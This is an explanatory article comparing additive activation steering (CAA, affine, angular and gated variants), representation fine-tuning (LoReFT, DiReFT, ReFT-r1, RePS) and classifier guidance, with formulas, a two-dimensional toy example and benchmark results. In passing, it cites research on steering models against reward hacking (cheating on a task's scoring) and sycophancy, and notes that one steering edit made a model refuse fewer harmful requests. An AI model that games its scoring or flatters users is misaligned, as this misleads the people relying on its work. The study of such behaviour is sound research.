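# Additive steering, representation fine-tuning and classifier guidance compared as ways to control language models

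## Three ways to change a model's behaviour from inside

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers who want to change its behaviour, for instance to make it flatter users less, usually change either its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, or its input text. Anyone with access to the model's internals can instead directly change its activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it computes while running, without changing the weights or the input. Researchers call this activation steering, activation engineering or representation engineering, and they use these names loosely.

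Additive steering derives the edit from an average over contrasting examples, representation fine-tuning (ReFT) from training, and classifier guidance from a gradient that the system recomputes as it generates text.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. A stack of layers then recomputes these vectors in sequence. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector h at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In a typical model with seven billion weights, d is 4,096 and there are 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

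Elhage and colleagues, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describe each layer as a block with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both parts read from the token's running activation, called the residual stream, and add their results back to it. Adding one more vector to the stream is therefore the same kind of operation that the model's own parts perform. Every later layer computes from the altered activation, and attention can carry the change to later tokens.

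### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector would achieve little if the model scattered what it represents through those 4,096 numbers without any pattern. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that there is a pattern, and that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts a version of it in one line: each concept has its own vector, and the activation is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present,

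h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

On this picture, one strengthens a concept by adding more of its vector, and measures it by the activation's projection onto the concept's direction, which is how far the activation extends that way. The activation for an input about the Matterhorn, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), would have large projections onto the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" at the same time.

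The idea predates today's models. In some early word vectors, "queen" lay close to "king" plus a fixed male-to-female offset. Since then, researchers have disputed how general such regularities are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

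The survey by Lee and colleagues distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false, because language models represent the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. The weak form has plenty of support, including linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning, but no counterexample could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. The choice of feature mattered, for example, in a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reading its activations were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% accurate when trained to distinguish "my" stones from "yours". The model did represent the stones linearly,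 but not in the terms researchers first tried.

Steering along a direction works only if the model's later layers use that direction to produce the output. A linear classifier can show that a trait is readable from an activation, but not that the later layers use the corresponding direction, which only an intervention can show. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. The LessWrong post *An Introduction to Representation Engineering* notes that the search may have missed the right vector.

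Interventions tend to work best in the middle layers of the network. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found the largest effects around layer 13 of Meta's seven-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The reason is still unknown, and the main theoretical arguments for linear directions don't explain it because they apply only to the last layer.

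*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering can still work, because it needs roughly linear structure only at the place where one intervenes. The linear representation hypothesis does not have to hold for every concept or layer. This is reasonable, but it means that whether the structure is linear enough has to be decided separately for each behaviour.

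### Prompting, fine-tuning and LoRA

Any new method has to compete with three established ones.

Prompting means writing instructions into the input, often as a system prompt that precedes the user's message. It needs no training and hardly any data, but results can vary with the wording. It also adds little overhead when the model runs. In *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) calculates that a steering prompt of 100 tokens takes up about 2.5% extra memory in a context of 4,096 tokens, and that this share shrinks as contexts grow. A steering vector takes up around 0.02%. Wu concludes that low overhead is a poor argument for steering by itself, because prompting, the obvious alternative, has low overhead too.

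Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates a model's weights by gradient descent to make it more likely to produce a set of example responses. The change is lasting and applies to every input. Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of compute, and it can damage abilities that the examples did not cover, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual way to fine-tune a model while training far fewer parameters. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a change to them as the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has nearly 17 million entries, a LoRA change of rank 8 has only 65,536 numbers to learn. After training, developers can merge the change into the weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

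Ostermann and colleagues compare a model's computation to a path through a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way.

### Where the edit comes from

Additive steering adds a steering vector to a model's activations at a chosen strength. To compute the vector, a researcher runs the model on examples that show a behaviour and matching examples that do not, then takes the difference between the two groups' average activations. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, traces the term "steering vector" and the difference of means to a 2022 paper of his, which used such vectors to flip the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Turner and colleagues, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the difference from a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate". Panickssery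 and colleagues' contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over many pairs to reduce noise.

Representation fine-tuning is trained like ordinary fine-tuning, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *ReFT* (2024), Wu, Arora and colleagues use gradient descent to learn a small function that rewrites activations at chosen layers and token positions. Their main version, LoReFT, changes activations only within a few learned dimensions.

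Classifier guidance needs a second, smaller network that scores activations. During generation, the system computes which direction would raise the score and moves the current activation a few steps that way. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) did this with classifiers for attributes of the text. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024), Kong, Wang and colleagues introduced RE-Control, which replaces the classifier with a value function that estimates from the current activation how good the finished response will be. They designed it partly in reaction to methods that add the same perturbation throughout generation.

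| Method | Source of the edit | Does it depend on the current activation? | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive steering | Averaging over contrasting examples | No | Before use, plus one addition per edited token |
| Representation fine-tuning | Gradient training on example outputs | Yes | Mostly before use, plus a small fixed cost per prompt |
| Classifier guidance | Live gradient of a trained scorer | Yes | Before use, to train the scorer, and again throughout generation |

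The column on the current activation probably deserves the most attention. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), a major limitation of CAA is that it doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) sort the whole field by how each method's edit depends on the model's current state. They place CAA with the methods that apply a constant edit and ReFT with those whose edit scales with that state.

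Their experiments also vary how a vector is obtained separately from how it is applied. They train some vectors by gradient descent but add them as constants. They also take an averaged vector and apply it only where the activation has passed a threshold, which is called capping. So when ReFT does better than CAA in a test, the reason could be the training, the dependence on the activation, or both.

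Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to make a CAA vector, compared with ten minutes on two for fine-tuning with 1,000 examples. Classifier guidance takes the most computation. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026), a refinement of RE-Control, uses 100 gradient steps per intervention. Kong and colleagues still call their intervention fast because the value function has only two or three layers.

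### A two-dimensional example

A toy case makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose that activations have two entries instead of 4,096, and that the first entry tracks a trait, say flattery. The second stands for everything else the model needs to keep hold of, such as the topic of the conversation. Take two activations:

- A = (3, 2), from a context in which the model is already flattering the user;
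- B = (0, 2), from a context in which it is not.

Activations A and B have the same second entry, so they differ only in the trait. An edit that ignores the current activation moves both by the same amount in the same direction. An edit that depends on the activation can move one without moving the other. Any shift in the second entry represents a side effect of the edit.

The toy case's trait coordinate has a rough counterpart in real models. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes work on "persona vectors", in which the projection of the last prompt token's activation onto a trait direction predicts how strongly the response will show the trait. The trait direction is given in the toy case, but in a real model someone has to estimate it from examples, and the estimate will contain some of the "everything else".

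### Four questions, and what could answer them

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual argument for steering, which is that it tends to need less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and takes little compute to apply. Whether this argument holds depends on four questions.

The amount of data these methods need varies widely. Meek and colleagues computed an averaged direction against reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) from 24 transcripts. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports that RE-Control's value function used 349,000 prompts. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one transcript could run to 120 turns and contain many labelled passages.

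We can compare these methods by whether a vector or edit built on one kind of input still works on another, what else it changes, and whether it can replace fine-tuning or works better as an addition to it. Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on similar criteria, but they call their ratings indicative and note that few studies have compared steering with fine-tuning.

There are several kinds of evidence, each with its own limitations. Theory can establish what a type of edit can do under stated assumptions. For example, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a link between fine-tuning weights and training edits to activations. But even if an edit exists, a method may not find it from fifty examples.

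Experiments that give two methods the same data come closer to practice. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same multiple-choice questions they used to build their steering vectors, so the data can't explain any difference between the methods. The training settings still could, because they fine-tuned for a single pass at one learning rate, and a weak fine-tuning recipe makes steering look better by comparison.

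Benchmarks compare many methods on the same tasks, but they also fix what counts as success. AxBench, the best-known benchmark in this area, scores whether a method can make a model bring a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. A method could do this well and still be poor at making a model honest.

Audits for unintended changes detect only the kinds they test for. Panickssery and colleagues tested their steered models on 570 general-knowledge questions and found no significant loss. Such a test would miss the side effect Zou and colleagues found in another study, where steering a model towards happiness made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

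Trials test a method on a real alignment problem, under conditions close to those of actual use. They are small because they are slow. Meek and colleagues tested each setting twice on each of 30 programming tasks, with one model, and a single run could take three to four hours. Several settings produced no hacking in any of the 60 runs, but the 90% confidence interval for the true hacking rate still reaches 4%.

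## How contrastive activation addition works

For each behaviour, CAA turns a set of multiple-choice questions into one vector. Panickssery and colleagues applied it to seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and corrigibility (letting people change the model).

### The procedure

Every question offers two answers, A and B, and only one of them shows the behaviour. One corrigibility question tells the model that someone would like to change it so that it uses more slang, and asks for its consent. Yes is the corrigible answer. The procedure then has six steps:

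1. Make two copies of each question. End one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the activation at the answer letter, at every layer.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first and average the differences over all questions. This gives one candidate vector per layer.
4. Add each layer's vector at strengths of −1 and +1 while the model answers held-out questions, and keep the layer with the largest effect.
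5. Try a range of strengths at that layer.
6. When the model is in use, add the vector at the chosen strength to the activation at every position after the user's prompt.

Let hᵢ⁺ be the activation at the letter that shows the behaviour in question i, and hᵢ⁻ the activation at the other letter. For N questions, the vector is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

and each activation h at the chosen layer becomes

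h′ = h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. A negative α makes the behaviour less likely.

A behaviour can be read from a single letter, even one the researcher supplied, because attention has brought the question and both answers into that position. Panickssery and colleagues checked what the model writes after each letter and found that it usually justifies the answer it was given, even one it would normally disagree with. Raj (2026) repeated the method on four models in *How Far Can You Steer?*, using between 204 and 900 pairs per behaviour.

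### Why the examples come in pairs

Suppose that the activation at the answer letter is a sum of parts: one for the question, one for the letter, one for the behaviour, and some noise. Both copies of a question contain the same question part, so subtraction removes it. For question i, this leaves

hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ = b + sᵢa + eᵢ,

where b is the behaviour's vector, a is the difference between the letters A and B, and eᵢ is noise. The sign sᵢ is +1 if A is the answer that shows the behaviour and −1 if B is. Averaging over many questions shrinks the noise, but it removes the letter term only if the behaviour's answer is A about as often as B.

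Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by answer letter, but they could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly at layer 10.

Pairing can't remove something that always accompanies the behaviour. If the sycophantic answers in a dataset are also the more cheerful ones, some cheerfulness will end up in v, however many questions the researcher adds.

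In the two-dimensional example, suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (1, 0), which points only along the trait because the errors in the second entry cancel. At strength 2, CAA adds (2, 0) to every activation, so A moves from (3, 2) to (5, 2) and B moves from (0, 2) to (2, 2). The topic entry stays at 2 in both, as it should. But CAA adds the same vector to A as to B, even though the model was already flattering the user in A.

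### Earlier methods, and DiffMean

CAA grew out of Activation Addition, a method from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that uses a single pair of prompts. Activation Addition pads two short prompts to the same number of tokens, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position, and adds the result to the activations at a chosen place in the user's prompt. In one experiment with GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, the pair was "weddings" and a blank space. Steering at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. That layer was the sixth, much earlier than is usual for CAA.

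A vector made from a single pair includes the trait and everything else that differs between the two prompts. In the toy case, the first pair alone would give (2, 1), and adding it once would move A to (5, 3), changing the topic along with the trait. Panickssery and colleagues criticised Activation Addition for working inconsistently across behaviours and prompts.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, edited a different part of the model. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and they trained a linear classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy, while many were no better than chance. They then changed only the K most accurate heads, replacing a head's output x with

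x′ = x + ασθ,

where θ is the truthful direction for that head and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ. Strength is therefore in units of each head's normal variation. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the edit raised the share of truthful answers from the Alpaca model from 32.5% to 65.1%, though pushing harder made the answers less helpful.

Li and colleagues tried two main sources for θ. One was the difference between the average true and false activations, the same kind of difference CAA uses. The other was the classifier's weights. Moving along those weights is equivalent to taking one gradient step on the classifier's score, so this version is close to classifier guidance, except that the direction never changes.

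Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "representation engineering" in *Representation Engineering*, where they wanted to read concepts as well as control them. Their basic technique, linear artificial tomography, prompts the model to consider the amount of some concept in a text and records its activations. It then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which differences between activations vary most. Unlike CAA, this works without labels, but the direction's sign is arbitrary, so someone still has to determine which end means "more honest". CAA's pairs are also more alike, since they differ by a single token.

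DiffMean has almost the same formula as CAA but uses different data. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average activation over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones. If each side has the same number of activations, this equals the average of the paired differences.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 72 positive and 72 negative examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, which were responses that incorporated the concept. The negative examples, shared across all concepts, were the steered model's own responses to separately chosen instructions. DiffMean also averages over every token instead of using only the answer letter. Subtracting the averages is not guaranteed to remove the effects of the question or the writing style, so a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge could include some of the difference between GPT-4o mini's prose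 and the steered model's. A DiffMean score on AxBench is therefore only indirect evidence about how CAA performs with well-matched pairs.

### Variants that change the fixed shift

Researchers have tried to improve on CAA's constant shift by resetting the trait before adding to it, by rotating the activation, and by adding the vector only in some contexts.

**Affine steering.** *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* proposes first removing however much of the trait is already there. Write proj(h) for the part of h that lies along v, and m for the average activation of examples without the behaviour. The edit is

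h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(m) + αv.

The strength now sets the level of the trait instead of the size of the change. A strength of 0 corresponds to the typical level without the behaviour, and 1 to the typical level with it. In the toy case, if the first entry of m is 0, strength 2 moves both A and B to (2, 2), which makes A less flattering.

The formula includes the proj(m) term because the typical level of a trait is rarely zero. Without it, a recurrent model called Hermes Eagle produced nonsense, while the full formula gave coherent text. Control was still imperfect in Llama 3 8B, where harmful and harmless prompts led to nearly equal refusal rates at strengths of −0.5 and 1.5 instead of the 0 and 1 that the derivation predicts. Developers also don't always want equal rates, since a useful model should refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

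*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the activation instead of adding a vector to it. Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, so an additive steering strength that suits one layer can be far too weak or too strong for another. Many current models also rescale activations to a standard length before each attention and MLP step, which suggests that direction matters more than length.

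Vu and Nguyen choose a plane with two perpendicular axes. The first, b₁, is the difference-of-means direction, and the second, b₂, captures how that direction varies across layers. If p is the part of h in the plane and ‖p‖ is its length, the edit is

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

The target angle θ replaces the strength α. Rotation doesn't change the length of h or anything outside the plane. The toy case has only two dimensions, so the plane is the whole space, and rotating B onto the trait axis gives (2, 0), which erases the topic. A real model with 4,096 dimensions has 4,094 outside the plane, but other features may lie partly in it. Vu and Nguyen think this overlap explains why two models with about three billion weights wrote incoherent text at many angles.

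Their adaptive version, which rotates an activation only if it already points towards the feature, kept the text more coherent. *Selective Steering* (2026) instead rotates activations only in layers where examples with and without the behaviour fall on opposite sides of zero along the feature direction.

**Gating.** Conditional activation steering (CAST), from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), keeps the addition but puts a switch in front of it:

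h′ = h + gαv.

The gate g is 1 if the model's activation is similar enough to a second vector, which represents the context where steering should happen, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we want to remove flattery from the toy case with α = −3, and open the gate only when the activation's cosine similarity to the trait direction is above 0.5. A has a similarity of 0.83, so it moves to (0, 2). B has a similarity of 0, so it stays where it is. Without the gate, B would have moved to (−3, 2).

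The gate requires choosing the layer at which to check the condition, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), finding these settings took between 30 minutes and an hour per model. The resulting gates had F1 scores of only 70–73%, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Gates can also fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST's gate treated maths problems as harmful requests, so the models refused them and scored 0% on two maths benchmarks.

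### The cost of choosing a layer and a strength

Applying a CAA vector takes almost no extra computation, and building one takes only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model without the gradient computations needed for training. Most of the work is finding a good layer and strength.

For each behaviour, Raj tested every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then nine layers around the best one at nine strengths between −2 and 2. In a 32-layer model, that means testing 64 settings in the first stage and 81 in the second, each on the whole validation set. The best layers were 35–52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5, so a layer that works in one model family may be a poor choice in another.

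Strengths also transfer badly between models. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on three small models and found that success first rises with strength and then falls as the model becomes oversteered. For one steering method, Llama 3.2 3B needed strengths less than a twentieth of those for the other two models. Raj makes strengths easier to compare by dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer. Researchers can use this ratio to check whether two experiments steered equally strongly, but they still have to search for a strength that works.

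The search usually chooses the layer first and the strength second, which could also miss the best combination, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. They gave the seven behaviours' vectors equal lengths but did not equalise lengths across layers, and each layer might have had its own best strength.

Each trial on a multiple-choice test takes little compute, because it only requires reading the probabilities of two letters. With open-ended answers, each trial requires generating text and having another model grade it. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reduce the number of trials. For each layer, they measured how well the difference vectors from individual examples agree in direction, which requires no steering. They then ran an automated search over only the 15 layers with the highest agreement.

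Across 20 concepts and three models, this shortcut reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The final score barely changed on average, but it fell noticeably in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

Some concepts still required long searches. Robertson and colleagues explain this with "granularity", which is high when the differences point in similar directions for prompts about the same question but in other directions for other questions. The average then fits no question well. Higher granularity went with longer searches (a correlation of 0.44) and lower best scores (−0.46). These correlations are moderate, so high granularity can indicate that a concept will be difficult but does not reliably predict the outcome.

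In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found a stronger predictor for a narrower task. He applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and measured how often the correct next token ranked first. Across 24 simple concepts, a concept's score at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with its largest steering effect in each of five models. The tests covered only one-token answers, and the best layers were late. In Gemma 2 2B, steering factual concepts at the middle layer had no effect. The common advice to steer at middle layers seems to suit broad behaviours such as refusal better than specific facts.

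### Does CAA work on larger models?

The first study of this question gave a discouraging answer. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The largest effect on refusal shrank as the models grew, following the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of weights in billions. That gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the fall comes between 7 and 13 billion.

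Calling this result a "scaling law" overstates the evidence. The curve has three adjustable numbers and the study tested three model sizes, so a close fit is little guide to other sizes. Ali and colleagues also left testing stronger vectors for future work. They suggest that the extra computation in larger models overwhelms the vector. If so, a stronger vector might restore the effect.

Later results on model size are mixed. Billa found that the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 as Pythia models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, with no further gain after 2.8 billion. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion weights on a score that combines success, coherence and diversity. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 configurations and the larger one in 2.

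*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found significant steering effects in all five of its large models (24 to 72 billion weights). It detected no trend with size among Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights. Steering probably gets harder in some larger models, but the steep early decline in Llama 2 does not look like a general rule. None of these experiments used a model with more than 72 billion weights.

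## How low-rank representation fine-tuning works

CAA computes its vector from activations alone, without checking how adding the vector affects the model's output. Representation fine-tuning instead uses gradient descent to adjust its edit until the edited model gives a high probability to a set of example responses. The edit's form comes from an interpretability experiment called the interchange intervention.

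### From swapped activations to LoReFT

An interchange intervention tests what information an activation carries. A researcher runs the model on one input, replaces one activation with the value it had on another input, and runs the later layers as usual. Suppose the first input is "What is the capital of France?" and the second is "What is the capital of Japan?" If replacing the activation changes the answer from Paris to Tokyo, the activation carried information about which country the question named.

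Swapping a whole activation also moves everything else it carries. *ReFT* therefore starts from a narrower version, which swaps only the part of the activation that lies along r chosen directions. If h is the activation on the first input and s the activation on the second, the result is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh).

R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, and each row is one of the directions. The rows are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Rh is the list of h's r coordinates along those directions, and Rs is the same list for s. Multiplying by Rᵀ turns a list of r coordinates back into a vector with d entries. The formula replaces h's coordinates along the r directions with those of s and leaves everything perpendicular to those directions unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, with R = (1, 0), swapping B's trait into A changes A from (3, 2) to (0,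 2).

A swap needs a second input that already has the right coordinates, and a developer who wants a model to do a task better usually has no such input. LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace ReFT, calculates the new coordinates from h itself:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

W is another matrix with r rows and d columns, and b is a list of r numbers. Training adjusts R, W and b. With d = 4,096 and r = 4, one edit has 32,772 numbers to learn.

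In this example, R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0.5) and b = 1. R picks out the trait entry, and Wh + b gives its new value, which is half the topic entry plus 1. For A = (3, 2), the new value is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the edit adds −1 to the old value of 3 and A becomes (2, 2). B = (0, 2) has the same topic entry, so it also becomes (2, 2). CAA at strength 2 moved A to (5, 2) and B to (2, 2) because it adds a fixed amount to the trait, whereas LoReFT sets the trait to a value that can vary with the context. If the topic entry were 4, the trait would become 3.

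LoReFT can also reproduce simpler edits. If W = R, the two terms containing h cancel, leaving only a constant shift, as in CAA. If W = 0, the edit sets the coordinates to the same values on every input, much like affine steering. Training can produce either of these edits or a different one, depending on what lowers the loss on the example responses. The learned directions therefore need not match any concept a person would recognise, whereas the toy case assumes that R points along the trait.

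### The loss, the layers and the positions

The training loss is the one that supervised fine-tuning uses. For a prompt x and an example response with tokens y₁ to yₘ, it is

loss = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where p is the edited model's probability for the next token. At each step the model sees the example's own earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. The gradient passes back through the frozen later layers and changes only R, W and b.

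LoReFT edits only the hidden representations of prompt tokens. The developer chooses how many tokens to edit at the start (p) and end (s) of the prompt, which layers to edit, and whether edits at different positions in a layer share parameters. These edits affect the response only through attention, whereas CAA also edits the representations of response tokens directly. With p and s fixed, LoReFT adds the same amount of computation for a prompt of 5,000 tokens as for one of 50.

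*ReFT* got its best instruction-following results by editing the first five and last five tokens at four layers, with rank 4. Editing a single position always did worse than editing several, but editing too many could slow training. Higher ranks did not reliably improve results. *ReFT* recommends starting with all layers and a low rank, then removing layers if the edit has too many parameters.

A very small edit can make a model reproduce a long passage. In one test, the researchers removed W and trained a rank-one edit with 4,097 parameters at one layer, on the last prompt token only. The edit made the original seven-billion-parameter LLaMA reproduce the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. With random tokens, the model could reproduce only about 128, so it had probably memorised much of the book already. Still, an edit with few parameters can memorise its training examples.

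### DiReFT and its likeness to LoRA

DiReFT is a simpler version that trains faster. It drops the orthonormal rows and the subtraction of the old coordinates:

h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b).

LoRA also uses the product of two narrow matrices, but adds it to one of the model's weight matrices, which acts on every token. DiReFT applies its product directly to the residual stream at chosen positions. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives a closer link between the two approaches for small changes.

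DiReFT and LoReFT can express the same edits. Setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R turns the DiReFT formula into the LoReFT one, and a similar substitution works in the other direction. Any difference in their results must therefore come from how well training finds a good edit.

An experiment in *ReFT* removed terms from LoReFT one at a time. It used the two smallest original LLaMA models and measured each model's average accuracy across four arithmetic tests.

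| Edit | Effect on the chosen coordinates | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + Rᵀb | Shifts them by a constant | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | Sets them to constants | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| LoReFT | Sets them to values computed from h | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| DiReFT | Can do the same as LoReFT | 40.6 | 48.0 |

These results suggest that making an edit depend on the activation matters, at least for arithmetic. Gradient descent trained all four edits, so training alone cannot explain why the constant shift scored 10 or 11 points lower than LoReFT. The comparison is imperfect because the two constant edits had half as many parameters and used settings tuned for LoReFT.

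### Versions with a single direction

For steering towards one concept, a single direction may be enough. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested two trained methods of this kind.

The supervised steering vector is a trained constant:

h′ = h + w.

Training adjusts w by gradient descent to raise the probability of responses that contain the concept. The edit has the same form as CAA's, but CAA computes its vector by averaging.

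Rank-1 representation fine-tuning, or ReFT-r1, trains one direction to do two jobs: detecting a concept and steering towards it. It gives each token i a detection score,

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w),

where w has length 1. It then takes the mean m of the k highest scores in the text and edits every token by the same amount:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + mw.

The loss adds a penalty to the usual term:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + λ Σ aᵢ,

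where the second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pushes w towards a direction that responds strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest. If a text consisted of just the activations A and B from the toy case, with w = (1, 0) and k = 1, the scores would be 3 and 0. Both tokens would then move by (3, 0), to (6, 2) and (3, 2).

After training, ReFT-r1 no longer uses m to steer. The researcher adds αw at a chosen strength, exactly as with DiffMean. Despite its name, ReFT-r1 therefore steers additively, and a good score for it is weak evidence about how well edits that depend on the activation work.

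On AxBench, the supervised steering vector came last and ReFT-r1 came first among the single-direction methods. Later work suggests that the steering vector's poor result came from its training procedure rather than from using a trained constant as the edit.

### RePS: training on preferences

The losses so far reward a model for producing the wanted response, but don't directly compare it with the response the model would otherwise have given. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS), a loss that makes this comparison. Each training example has one instruction and two responses: y⁺, which contains the concept, and y⁻, which does not. The training set has 72 such examples per concept.

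RePS trains the edit in two directions. When steering adds the concept, y⁺ should become more probable than y⁻. When steering removes it, the order should reverse. For a single vector w, removal means

h′ = h − (max(0, h · w) / ‖w‖²) w,

which deletes the part of h that points along w and does nothing if h points the other way. In the toy case, with w = (1, 0), A moves to (0, 2) and B stays where it is.

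Write p₊ for the model's probabilities when steering adds the concept, p₋ for its probabilities when steering removes it, and |y| for the number of tokens in a response. The two comparisons are

Δ₊ = β₊ log p₊(y⁺) / |y⁺| − log p₊(y⁻) / |y⁻|,

Δ₋ = β₋ log p₋(y⁻) / |y⁻| − log p₋(y⁺) / |y⁺|,

and the loss is −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dividing by length keeps long responses from dominating. The weight β₊ is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model finds y⁺ much less likely than y⁻. This is common, since few models would mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. β₋ works the same way with the two responses swapped.

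An earlier preference method, BiPO, measures each response's probability relative to the unedited model. Wu and colleagues suspect that this keeps the steered model too close to its normal behaviour to allow drastic changes, and RePS omits the comparison. They also choose the steering strength at random during training, so the vector has to work at many strengths. Without this step, scores varied much more across training settings.

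Training with random steering strengths and searching broadly over settings helped even with the ordinary loss. On one AxBench test, a vector trained this way scored 0.66 out of 2, compared with 0.07 for the original supervised steering vector, so a trained constant vector can evidently work well. Replacing the ordinary loss with RePS improved the vector's score in all six tests, but by only 0.01 to 0.10.

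The pairs share a possible flaw with the original AxBench data. GPT-4o mini wrote only the responses that contain the concept, so training could pick up some of GPT-4o mini's style along with the concept.

### The original LoReFT experiments

The experiments in *ReFT* covered four kinds of task. LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. On the commonsense tasks with the smallest LLaMA model, the number of trained parameters was 0.031% of the model's parameter count for LoReFT and 0.826% for LoRA.

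| Task and measure | Model | LoReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, mean accuracy on 8 tests | LLaMA 7B | 80.2 | 74.7 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 81.8 | 77.6 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 |
| Arithmetic, mean accuracy on 4 tests | LLaMA 7B | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| Instruction-following, win rate | Llama 2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| GLUE (language understanding), mean score on 8 tests | RoBERTa base | 84.2 | 84.7 |
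| | RoBERTa large | 88.2 | 88.1 |

LoReFT was clearly ahead on commonsense questions, where the model only has to name the right option. It also did better on instruction-following, where GPT-4 compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and it beat full fine-tuning, which scored 80.9. The two methods were about equal on GLUE.

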